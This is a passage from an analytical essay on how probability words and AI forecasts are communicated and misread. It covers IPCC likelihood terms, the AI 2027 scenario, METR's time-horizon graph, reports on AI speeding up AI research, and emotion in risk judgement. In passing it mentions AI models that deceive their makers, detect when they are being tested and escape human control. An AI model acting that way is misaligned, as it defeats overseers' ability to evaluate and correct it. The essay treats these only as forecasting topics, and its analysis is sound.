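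In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested how laypeople interpret the likelihood terms, using 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from the IPCC's fourth report, two each for "very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". According to *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, which reanalyses the data, participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the report's authors meant.

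Participants' answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, gives the example of a sentence about heat waves and heavy rain, which the IPCC considered "very likely" to become more frequent. Only a small minority of participants interpreted this as more than 90%, and most put it at around 70%. The same tendency makes outcomes described as "very unlikely" seem more probable than the IPCC meant.

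Giving readers the official definitions does not help much. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes experiments in which participants could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, but this made their interpretations only slightly more consistent with it. People gave the same term very different values and sometimes reversed the intended order of the terms.

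Printing the numbers beside the word worked better. For the most extreme terms, it doubled the share of interpretations that matched the IPCC's definitions in Budescu's international study. But if only a small minority of readers understands a term correctly without the numbers, doubling that share may still leave most readers wrong. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to let its authors narrow the printed range when the data justify it, as in "Likely (65%–75%)".

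According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, several reviews have found that individuals use probability words consistently but differ from one another in what they mean by them. One person might always take "likely" to mean at least 50%, and another at least 75%. Other studies have found that even one person's interpretation can change with the context. *Verbal probabilities* adds that it can depend on how memorable or severe the consequences are.

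Some of the climate findings are therefore easier to apply to AI than others. Readers will probably disagree about what "unlikely" means in a forecast about AI, since readers of intelligence reports and people in two dozen countries have disagreed about such terms. But the average probability they assign to the word could be quite different when the outcome is human extinction rather than more frequent heat waves.

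### Two phrases for the same probability

Readers can form different impressions from two phrases even when they attach similar numbers to both. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues compared negative terms such as "unlikely" with positive ones such as "a small possibility" in eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 participants in total.

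In one experiment with 481 UK residents, participants took "unlikely" to mean 24% on average and "a small possibility" to mean 19%. Although "unlikely" conveyed a slightly higher probability, it drew attention to the event not happening. Participants completed a flood forecast by choosing a reason, such as the area being close to the river or far from it. When the forecast said "unlikely", 97% chose a reason against a flood, compared with 20% when it said "a small possibility".

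The participants then imagined a climate scientist using one of the phrases about a rise in temperature during a televised discussion. When the scientist said "unlikely", 48% thought the scientist disagreed with the others, compared with 22% for "a small possibility". Participants also chose a rise in sea level that each phrase might describe. For "unlikely", 60% picked an amount that none of the climate models they were shown had projected, compared with 11% for "a small possibility".

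One explanation is that people often use "unlikely" to contradict someone. In earlier research that Juanchich and colleagues cite, people more often described a 30% probability as "unlikely" after hearing an estimate of 50%, and as "a chance" after hearing 10%. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10% might likewise say "unlikely" when answering Soares and "a real chance" when answering someone who thinks the risk is zero. A reader who sees only one of those replies could misjudge what the speaker believes.

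Another experiment compared words with numbers. It gave 802 people one of four statements, all attributed to the IPCC, about whether global warming will reach 3 °C:

| Wording | Scientists out of 100 thought to agree | Participants who focused on it happening |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely to reach 3 °C | 42 | 34% |
| There is a small probability that it will | 59 | 75% |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 | 79% |
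| It is likely that it will not | 40 | 39% |

The range of percentages had much the same effect as "a small probability". The range is not an exact translation of "unlikely", because the IPCC's term also covers probabilities below 10%. But this difference can't explain why "a small probability", which has no such lower limit, also made people think that more scientists agreed.

The results for concern were less consistent. People were about equally worried by all four wordings in that experiment, but in a later one with 873 participants, "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely". Wording can also affect what people do. In a computer game from earlier research, players were less likely to evacuate when told a landslide was "unlikely" than when told there was "a small probability" of one.

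The effect on perceived agreement was small or absent when a projection was higher than participants expected. Extinction by AI would be far beyond what many people expect, so the choice between "unlikely" and "a small probability" may have less effect on how many experts they think agree. Juanchich and her colleagues studied UK adults reading about the climate, so their results can't show whether this is the case.

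### Do numbers and admissions of doubt cost trust?

In *Words or Numbers?* (2021), the psychologists Mandeep Dhami and David Mandel argue for using numerical probabilities in intelligence analysis. They accept that analysts find numbers harder to produce and that some readers will misunderstand them, but argue that training can reduce those problems, whereas words are inherently vague. Numbers also make it possible to check an analyst's calibration, because nobody can score "a serious possibility" without first deciding what probability it meant.

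An analyst can give a rough number, such as "about 10%" or "5% to 20%", which is still much clearer than "a serious possibility". The usual objection to numbers is that a precise figure suggests more knowledge than the analyst has. *Verbal probabilities* explains that many organisations prefer words in order to avoid false precision and an "illusion of rigor", and Kent gave up his eleven-phrase scale for much the same reason. But this is a better argument against "11.4%" than against numbers in general.

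Ranges can also mislead readers. Juanchich and her colleagues cite a study in which people thought climate scientists who gave wide prediction intervals were less certain, although a wider interval is more likely to contain the true value. A forecaster who gives an honest range of 1% to 40% may therefore seem to know less than one who says 9% to 11% without good reason.

The statistician David Spiegelhalter and several psychologists tested whether admitting uncertainty makes people trust information less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports their five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read facts about topics such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers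 and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of as a numerical range.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to publish a range, but these ranges were for measured facts, such as official statistics, and showed how far off the measurement might be. A probability of AI catastrophe doesn't come from a measurement, so readers might be less forgiving of a range around it.

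Trust may also depend on what people expect the speaker to know. The Actuary's *Communicating Uncertainty* (2025) describes a study of companies that raise money from investors before choosing a business to buy. Derek Harmon and Ivana Naumovska counted words such as "may" and "could" in the companies' filings between 2003 and 2019. Companies had more successful share offerings when they expressed less uncertainty about things the founders knew more about than investors did, and when they expressed more uncertainty about things neither side could know, such as which business the company would eventually buy.

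AI companies know more than the public about their current models, so vague answers about those may look evasive. But nobody knows whether people will be able to control a superintelligence, and a company that admits this may be more believable. The comparison with the filings is only suggestive, because investors with money at stake may read them differently from the public, and the filings differed in more than their wording.

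### How AI experts word their uncertainty

None of these experiments on readers used forecasts about AI. The nearest one, on "1 in X" answers to questions about existential risk, measured how people state a probability, not how they understand someone else's. For now, writers on AI must rely on findings from climate science, intelligence analysis and official statistics.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the nearest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote it with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. In the executive summary, the forecasts to 2030 and the discussion of loss of control, they use "likely" and "plausible" without giving either word a numerical range or rating their confidence on a fixed scale.

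For example, they forecast that AI will "likely" automate a wide range of cognitive tasks, and they estimate that the share of people using AI "likely" remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. On the IPCC's scale, "likely" would mean a probability of at least 66% in both cases, but without a scale a reader can't tell whether the authors meant 60% or 95%.

The wording is vaguest for loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly". Some experts consider it implausible, while others think it "sufficiently likely" to deserve attention given how severe it could be. A reader can't tell what probability either group has in mind.

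With so many contributors, the authors had good reason not to choose a single probability. But Kent's Board also chose a phrase that everyone could accept, and the phrase hid wide disagreement. Publishing the spread of the experts' estimates would show the disagreement without making anyone compromise on a number.

They also avoid predicting how fast AI will progress. By 2030, they write, it is "plausible" that progress could stall, slow down, continue at its current pace or accelerate. Kent would have objected to "plausible that progress could", because he told writers not to double up such words. Otherwise, their use of "plausible" is close to how he wanted analysts to use "possible", to identify outcomes worth preparing for when nobody can give the odds. Readers should not assume the four scenarios are equally likely.

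The paper does give some probabilities, but even a precise number can confuse readers when it isn't clear whose estimate it is. In a pilot study the paper reports, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would speed up enough to fit six years of progress into two, and superforecasters gave 8%. The paper adds that "forecasters' estimates" rose to 18% in scenarios where AI systems outperform people on month-long research projects. This is presumably the superforecasters' estimate, since 18% is lower than the experts' 20%, but readers have to work that out for themselves.

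Some statements could also use a confidence rating. In the executive summary, the authors write without qualification that current systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control. They warn in the same paragraph that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Both can be true, but the second is a reason to be less confident in the first, and readers have to decide how much less. The authors list many of the unknowns under "Evidence gaps", which is useful, but ratings would be easier to compare across risks.

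One proposal is for AI safety researchers to adopt the IPCC's likelihood terms. Climate scientists have used and refined them during decades of public controversy, and a common vocabulary would make it easier to notice when two people disagree. The main drawback is that the terms at the ends of the scale cover very different probabilities. "Exceptionally unlikely" would cover the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100, the sceptics' 0.1% for an existential catastrophe, and a chance of one in a billion. "Virtually certain" would cover both Yudkowsky's 99.5% and a probability of 99.9999%. People who care about those differences would still need numbers.

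Researchers would also have to choose between ranges that overlap, like the IPCC's, and separate ones, like Kent's. Overlapping ranges suit an author who only wants to claim that a risk is at least 66% likely. Separate ranges give the reader more information, but the author has to be more precise.

The climate experiments suggest putting the numbers beside the word each time instead of in a table at the back. That would make the probability clearer, but it might not remove the impression left by the word. In "unlikely (10–33%)", for example, the word draws attention to the event not happening, even though the range draws attention to the chance that it will.

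## How do AI forecasts lose their uncertainty on the way to the public?

Most people never see the document in which a forecast first appeared. They see a headline, a summary or a chart on social media, whose creator had to leave something out. Often this is the condition on which the forecast depends, the interval around it, the definition of the outcome or the deadline. Journalists, enthusiasts, critics and the forecasters themselves all leave out such details.

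### The year in the title of AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a story told almost month by month. In it, an American company automates its own programming in 2027, its AI systems speed up AI research, and superintelligence follows within about a year. The story then splits into two endings, one in which AI kills nearly everyone and another in which the company slows down in time and people survive.

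AI 2027 describes a single scenario, but its authors did not claim to know when it would happen. At publication, Kokotajlo's median year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, was 2028. His co-author Eli Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder", an AI better than the best human programmers, was 2030, and his forecast had a long tail that ran past 2050. The authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely, was 2027.

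The most likely year for an event (the mode) can be much earlier than the year by which it is at least 50% likely to have happened (the median). For example, a forecaster might give 4% to the years before 2027, 16% to 2027, 13% to 2028, 11% to 2029, 10% to 2030, and less than 10% to each later year. The mode is 2027, but the cumulative probability does not pass 50% until 2030, and the forecaster gives an 80% chance that the event happens after 2027 or never.

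*AI 2027* first dropped the interval in its own title, which gives only the most likely year. Many readers then treated the scenario as a schedule. In November 2026 thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, described new findings about Anthropic as "several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline". Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, lists the scenario among forecasts that real-world results have contradicted. Comparing events with a scenario is a fair way to check it, but events running a year behind the scenario are little evidence against a forecast whose median was later.

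The authors have tried to correct this impression. In November 2025 they added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. By then Kokotajlo was telling people to expect AGI around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. Anyone who took the title as the prediction would have seen a three-year delay, although his median had moved by about two years. After news reports overstated how far the authors had changed their minds, they published a longer clarification in January 2026. In April they moved their dates earlier again.

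Kokotajlo has since given a forecast without his earlier interval. "Unfortunately, it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all," he wrote in a passage that Mother Jones quotes, adding that he was "scared, sad, and angry". "After all" implies that he had come to expect a later date, but the sentence contains no probability, so readers cannot tell whether he now gives 2027 a 40% or a 90% chance.

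### Why details persuade

A story with names, dates and motives is easier to imagine than a bare forecast, and people tend to find it more believable. But it is less probable, because every added detail must also come true. Judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

People can judge a detailed scenario more likely than a broader event that includes it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this with professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group's typical estimate was 0.47%, against 0.14% for the first, even though its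 scenario required an invasion as well as a suspension. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason to expect the suspension. A similar effect may explain why AI researchers gave higher estimates of catastrophe when AI Impacts named loss of control as the cause.

*AI 2027* has dozens of details, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of automating programming by the end of 2027. If it does, suppose there is a 50% chance that China steals the leading model, and if both happen, a 40% chance that a later model deceives its makers. The probability of the whole story is

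0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 4%

A reader who finds each step plausible may conclude that the whole story is plausible, or even that the chance of automation by 2027 is higher than 20%.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that catastrophe is improbable because the scenario in *AI 2027* is. The other 96% of the probability covers many different futures, some of which may also end badly. Critics who find an unlikely detail in the scenario have a good argument against that version of events, but they still need to address the other routes to catastrophe.

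### What the time-horizon graph measures

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. Its best-known product is a graph, first published in March 2025, that shows how long the tasks are that leading models can do. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

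The hours on the graph measure how long a person takes to complete a task. A model with a five-hour horizon might finish such a task in minutes, and it has not shown that it can work unattended for five hours. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR combined three sets of tasks, which range from 66 single steps that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

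The length of task an AI can do depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a 50% success rate on tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, but reached 80% only on tasks of 27 minutes. The usual S-shaped logistic curve through those two points predicts that the model will fail about 28% of one-hour tasks and succeed at about 43% of eight-hour ones. Most people told only that it "can do five-hour tasks" would expect it to do better on the one-hour tasks and worse on the eight-hour ones.

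Switching to a stricter standard would be difficult. In a note on the graph's limitations, METR (2026) explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far less than 1% of them faulty. If faulty tasks limited every model's success rate to 98%, every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

The intervals are wide and have become wider as models approach the limits of the test. In May 2026, METR gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Repeating "at least 16 hours" without the interval makes 16 sound like a guaranteed minimum, but the data are compatible with about half that. The upper end is about 6.5 times the lower, a difference of nearly eleven months of progress if horizons double every four months.

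METR called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. In the January note, it had already called speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". All the tasks in one of its main collections are self-contained, whereas most jobs that take people months involve working with others. Different reasonable ways of extending the collection could therefore produce quite different trends.

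### How the graph became a prophecy

METR's original paper forecast that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month, if the results carried over to real software work and the trend continued. Second Thoughts reports that people widely misread this as confirmation that AGI was less than five years away. They kept the deadline but dropped both conditions and replaced "many software tasks" with most human work.

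Some of the uncertainty was lost within METR. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus says the technical report included suitable warnings, but complains that METR's blog and tweets left them out and made claims the study did not support. He suggests that publicists or a language model might have written the posts, though he offers no evidence. A tweet showing a rising line reached many people who would never read the paper.

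People then cited the graph as support for almost any view they already held. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that techno-optimists took it as proof that AGI was near, people worried about AI safety took it as proof that disaster was near, and chief executives took it as a reason to change strategy. The graph doesn't measure how many jobs AI can replace or how likely an AI takeover is. In 2026 MIT Technology Review called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI". Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, told the magazine that there were "a bunch of ways that people are reading too much into the graph", as Thompson notes in his list of myths about it.

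People can also use uncertainty as an excuse to ignore the graph, but doubts about its vertical axis don't explain why newer models complete tasks that older ones failed. Marcus went on to argue that the graph "hardly makes sense" and rested on a flawed premise, because the time a person needs for a task is a strange measure of how difficult it is for a machine. That doubt is reasonable, and statisticians share some of it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's public data, treats what the plot is meant to estimate as an open question.

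METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was wide, running from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the result was still informative. Even the bottom of the interval is above the central estimate for Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* looks at the task results, which don't depend on the curve fitted to them. Of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

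A more careful critic would say which claim the uncertainty weakens. Understanding AI accepts that the latest Claude Opus was better than earlier models and questions only whether progress had sped up. It points out that nobody could say how much better the model was, so the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might have been real or a statistical artefact.

Caveats can also become garbled as people repeat them. The Decoder's short article lists as a weakness that METR's test "only covers 14 samples". Marcus counted 107 problems in the original collection, so the 14 must be only part of it. Repeating the smaller number would make the evidence look much thinner than it was.

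### Twice as fast at what?

On 5 November 2026 METR published a report on whether AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. Its staff had spent eleven weeks there with access to internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and had interviewed about 15 key employees.

The researchers concluded that Anthropic was "likely" improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Well-specified tasks are those a computer can mark automatically, or nearly so. They said they would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. If it is 1.3, a year now brings about 16 months of progress at the old pace, and if it is 3, a year brings three years of progress.

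METR's second, narrower calculation used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. METR estimated that progress on that index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

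News reports appeared within a day. Among them were ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Together with thezvi's summary, they show three different ways to lose a qualification:

| METR's finding | The retelling | What it lost |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving at around twice the earlier rate | ETV Bharat's first sentence: Anthropic is developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly" | The kind of task and the range |
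| A true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise the researchers | thezvi's summary: "CI ~1.3x-3x" | The fact that this range was a judgement and not a calculated confidence interval |
| The researchers did not see evidence of significant bottlenecks in the next 12 months, and were not confident about this | The Indian Express' heading: "No bottlenecks" | The difference between not finding an obstacle and there being none |

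Anyone who kept reading could easily find all of this. thezvi quotes METR's exact words further down, and The Indian Express gives the confidence interval for the index under its heading "Pace of progress has doubled". Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* has a subheading about the report's many caveats, but it opens by saying that METR "has warned" of the faster pace, which presents a measurement as a warning.

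The report also included a far more dramatic number from informal Slack polls, in which Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express listed this among its key takeaways. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort and partly because faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same amount. The article also gives METR's highly uncertain estimate that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, that estimate implies Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI.

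METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It deleted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which journalists then had no way to recover. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, but he accepted that it made METR's work harder to check. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

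Because of the redactions, readers received METR's interval without most of the reasons for it. That is a good reason to trust the estimate less than a result that outsiders have checked, particularly because METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access. It does not show that the estimate is wrong, since the redacted evidence could point in either direction. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much", which is fair, though the missing pages are not evidence of slow progress.

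Some people inferred much more than a doubling. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". The word "naively" matters because the inference assumes that the acceleration continues without obstacles.

### OpenAI's smaller number

OpenAI published its own measurements two weeks later, on 18 November. On a similar index, it found only a small increase in the rate of progress, and Mother Jones judged its data richer than the data in the public version of METR's report. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's frontier models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with an estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024 by the research group Epoch AI. That is about 17%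 faster. The article deserves some caution because it also claims that Hugging Face's own agents hacked the site in July.

The 1.17 figure and METR's 1.9 use different baselines, so comparing them doesn't show that OpenAI's research has accelerated much less than Anthropic's. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with Anthropic's own past, while the 14 points come from Epoch's trend for the industry's best models. That trend includes the months since August 2025, so any recent acceleration would raise both figures and shrink the gap between them. The smaller result is a good reason not to apply the Anthropic figure to the whole industry, but it does not show that METR was wrong about Anthropic.

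OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also estimates how often the company's agents completed real research tasks without help. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

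The headline of Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reduced this to almost half of research tasks, omitting their length. The article gives the length and includes OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. A short headline can keep more of this information. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* includes the length, attributes the claim to OpenAI, and goes on to say that humans are still central.

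These figures also show that METR's findings can mislead when people drop the qualifier "well-specified". On METR's tests, the best models had a 50% horizon of many hours by spring. In OpenAI's daily work in October, agents still failed slightly more than half of the tasks that take two to four hours. Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that the time-horizon graph is "wrong" and that the gap between forecasts and reality is growing. His data is strong evidence against reading the graph as a measure of ordinary research work, but METR never claimed that it was one, and Naam himself describes it as a measure of benchmark performance.

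Naam's claim about the trend is less secure. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's graph would predict. But the measured success rate would understate the agents' progress if researchers gave them harder work as they improved, and overstate it if researchers learned to delegate only what the agents do well. OpenAI's warning about the choice of tasks therefore applies to Naam's trend as much as to the company's own favorable results.

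## Does emotion distort judgements of risk?

Even when a forecast reaches the public with its range and conditions intact, feelings may affect how likely readers think the outcome is or how much they think it matters. For example, a frightening film might lead one viewer to raise their probability of extinction from 5% to 20%, and another to leave it at 5% but decide that 5% is intolerable. Evidence about what AI can do might show that the first viewer is wrong, but it can't refute the second, who hasn't changed their forecast.

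Many experiments don't separate judgements of how likely a harm is from judgements of how bad or unacceptable it would be. Psychologists often ask how "risky" something is on a scale from 1 to 10. A person who answers 8 may mean that harm is likely, that it would be terrible, or that nobody should have to accept it. Answers given as a frequency or a probability are easier to interpret.

### Moods that come from something else

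*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes integral emotions, which come from the thing a person is judging, from incidental emotions, which are unrelated to it. When someone estimates the danger from AI, fear of AI is an integral emotion, while gloom after a bad night's sleep is incidental. Incidental emotion carries no information about AI, so any change it causes in an estimate is a distortion. Integral emotion is harder to assess, because the evidence that frightened someone may also justify a higher estimate.

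The classic experiment on incidental emotion is from *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983), by the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky. They gave people a short newspaper-style report of a tragic event, then asked them to estimate how often various risks and other misfortunes occur. People who had read the report gave higher estimates for many of them. The increases were no larger for risks that resembled the one in the report, contrary to what Johnson and Tversky had expected. A happy story lowered the estimates by about as much as the sad one raised them.

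Reading a report of a fatal fire raised people's estimates of deaths from both fire and leukaemia. They might have treated the report as evidence that fires are common, but it is not evidence of how many people die of leukaemia, so mood is a better explanation for the increase in both.

Other experiments have found that a change in mood doesn't always affect how people behave towards risk. *Negative news exposure does not affect risk or ambiguity aversion* reports a study in which 229 participants watched a video of either negative or neutral news. On a measure of negative feeling, the average score rose from 13.4 to 18.9 in the group that saw negative news and barely changed in the other group. Yet the negative news did not make people more averse to risk or to ambiguity, where the odds are unknown.

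Alempaki and colleagues found a similar result in a series of experiments with more than 1,900 people. They primed participants with positive or negative experiences and found no systematic effect on how much risk they would take. Participants who felt better did take more risk, but that is weaker evidence of a causal effect, since they may have differed from the others in ways besides mood.

These results are compatible with Johnson and Tversky's, because choosing a gamble is different from estimating how often something happens. But they suggest that a week of grim headlines about AI may not make people more cautious.

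### Liking a technology

Paul Slovic, Melissa Finucane and their colleagues proposed that people often judge a risk by how they feel about it overall, a shortcut they called the affect heuristic. Someone asked how dangerous nuclear power is may answer based on how much they dislike it. If they judge its benefits the same way, then the more they dislike it, the more dangerous and less beneficial they will say it is.

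People tend to rate technologies they see as riskier as less beneficial, but there is little reason for actual risks and benefits to follow that pattern. A useful technology may be dangerous or safe, but people are unlikely to keep using one that is both dangerous and useless. Across real technologies, risk and benefit should therefore be unrelated or rise together.

Finucane and colleagues (2000), in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, tested the idea in two studies. In the first, time pressure, which leaves less room for analysis, strengthened the inverse relationship between perceived risks and perceived benefits. In the second, people who were told about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology also changed their ratings of the other. For example, those who read that the benefits were high then judged the risks to be lower.

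Efendic and his colleagues repeated the second study with 1,552 people, half of them in the United States and half in Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a description of each, and rated them again. Depending on the group, the descriptions presented the risks as high or low, or the benefits as high or low. The inverse relationship was strong, except that telling people the benefits were low did not change how risky they thought the technology was.

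This is good evidence that information about one side of a technology can change opinions of the other, but it doesn't show that feelings cause the change. Efendic and colleagues say that they did not test the mechanism and that a more cognitive explanation remains plausible. For example, some participants may have taken "beneficial" to mean beneficial overall, after subtracting the harm. They would then have had good reason to lower their benefit ratings when they learned that the risks were high.

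If the heuristic applies to AI, a boosterish account could make catastrophe seem less likely without mentioning it. A long description of the diseases AI will cure gives no information about whether anyone can control a superintelligence, but a reader who finishes it feeling warmly towards AI may think the danger is smaller. A catastrophist account could likewise make the cures seem less likely.

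Other researchers have measured feelings directly. In an experiment from *The Affective Bases of Risk Perception*, some participants imagined the bad consequences of taking a risk and others imagined the good ones. The two groups formed equally intense images, but those who imagined bad consequences felt worse and rated the risk 0.71 points higher. Based on a statistical analysis, the researchers attributed the difference to feelings. However, the groups also had different thoughts, and someone who has just listed the ways a plan could fail may rate it as riskier even without feeling worse. The analysis can't fully separate the effect of the feelings from that of the thoughts that produced them.

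### Fear, anger and hope

In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner argued that fear and anger have opposite effects on judgements of risk, so bad moods don't all make people more pessimistic. Frightened people tend to make pessimistic estimates because they feel uncertain and out of control, while angry people feel certain and in control, so their estimates are more like those of happy people. Lerner and Keltner reported this pattern both in people prone to fear or anger and in people they had made afraid or angry for the study.

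*Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (Lu, Efendic and Feldman, 2025) repeated the first three of the four original experiments as a single survey of 780 Americans. Participants reported how prone they were to each emotion and estimated their chances, compared with other people's, of good events, such as a home doubling in value, and bad ones, such as a heart attack. In the table, a positive number means that people more prone to the emotion were more optimistic, after adjusting for the other two emotions.

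| Events | Fear | Anger | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.21 | +0.22 | +0.34 |
| Good | −0.19 | +0.68 | +0.41 |
| Bad | −0.22 | −0.20 | +0.28 |

The first row supports Lerner and Keltner, but the last does not. Angry people were optimistic because they expected more good things to happen to them. They also expected more bad things, just as fearful people did. The bad events are the most relevant to forecasts of catastrophe, and the survey's results for them don't support the idea that anger makes people feel safer.

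The result for anger also depends on adjusting for fear and happiness. Before Lu and colleagues made that adjustment, angrier people were slightly less optimistic overall, with a correlation of −0.15. People prone to anger also tended to be prone to fear, with a correlation of 0.54. The theory therefore gives no clear prediction for someone like Kokotajlo, who described himself as scared, sad and angry all at once.

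The researchers added hope to the original design. Hopeful people were more optimistic about ambiguous events, contrary to Lerner and Keltner's theory, which implied that they should resemble fearful people in these cases because hope also involves uncertainty and a lack of control. After the researchers adjusted for all the other emotions, hope was associated with higher expectations of good events but had no clear association with expectations of bad ones. If that were also true of AI, hopeful people might exaggerate the chance of a cure for cancer without underestimating the chance of a disaster.

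These results are all correlations between a person's usual emotions and what they expect to happen in their own life. People with poor health or little money may be more fearful and also have good reason to expect more bad events. Lu and her colleagues did not repeat the experiment in which Lerner and Keltner induced the emotions, so the survey cannot show that fear caused the pessimism.

### Caring about the outcome and forgetting the odds

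*Risk as Feelings* (2001), a review by George Loewenstein, Elke Weber, Christopher Hsee and Ned Welch, argues that emotion may also change what people do about a risk without changing their estimate of it. The review focuses on anticipatory emotions, such as the dread someone feels while deciding, rather than the anticipated emotions that theories of decision-making had long included, such as the regret someone expects to feel if a gamble goes wrong. Dread depends heavily on how vividly people can picture an outcome and how soon it might happen, and much less on its probability. When people's feelings conflict with their considered estimate, they often act on their feelings. For example, a nervous flyer may choose to drive despite knowing that driving is more dangerous.

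The physical signs of dread can also be insensitive to probability. In a 1975 experiment by Elliott, people waiting for an electric shock had much the same heart rate whether the chance of receiving it was 50% or 100%.

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, argued that people pay less attention to probability when the outcome arouses strong feelings. In their best-known experiment, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. Seven of the 20 people who were certain to receive their choice preferred the kiss, compared with 14 of the 20 who had only a 1% chance of receiving it. The kiss seemed to lose less of its appeal than the money as the odds shrank.

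FORRT's catalogue of replications lists only one attempt to repeat that experiment, under the entry *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, and it failed. Of the 7,218 participants, 47% preferred the kiss when the chance was 1%, compared with 51% when it was certain. The difference was tiny and in the opposite direction to the original result.

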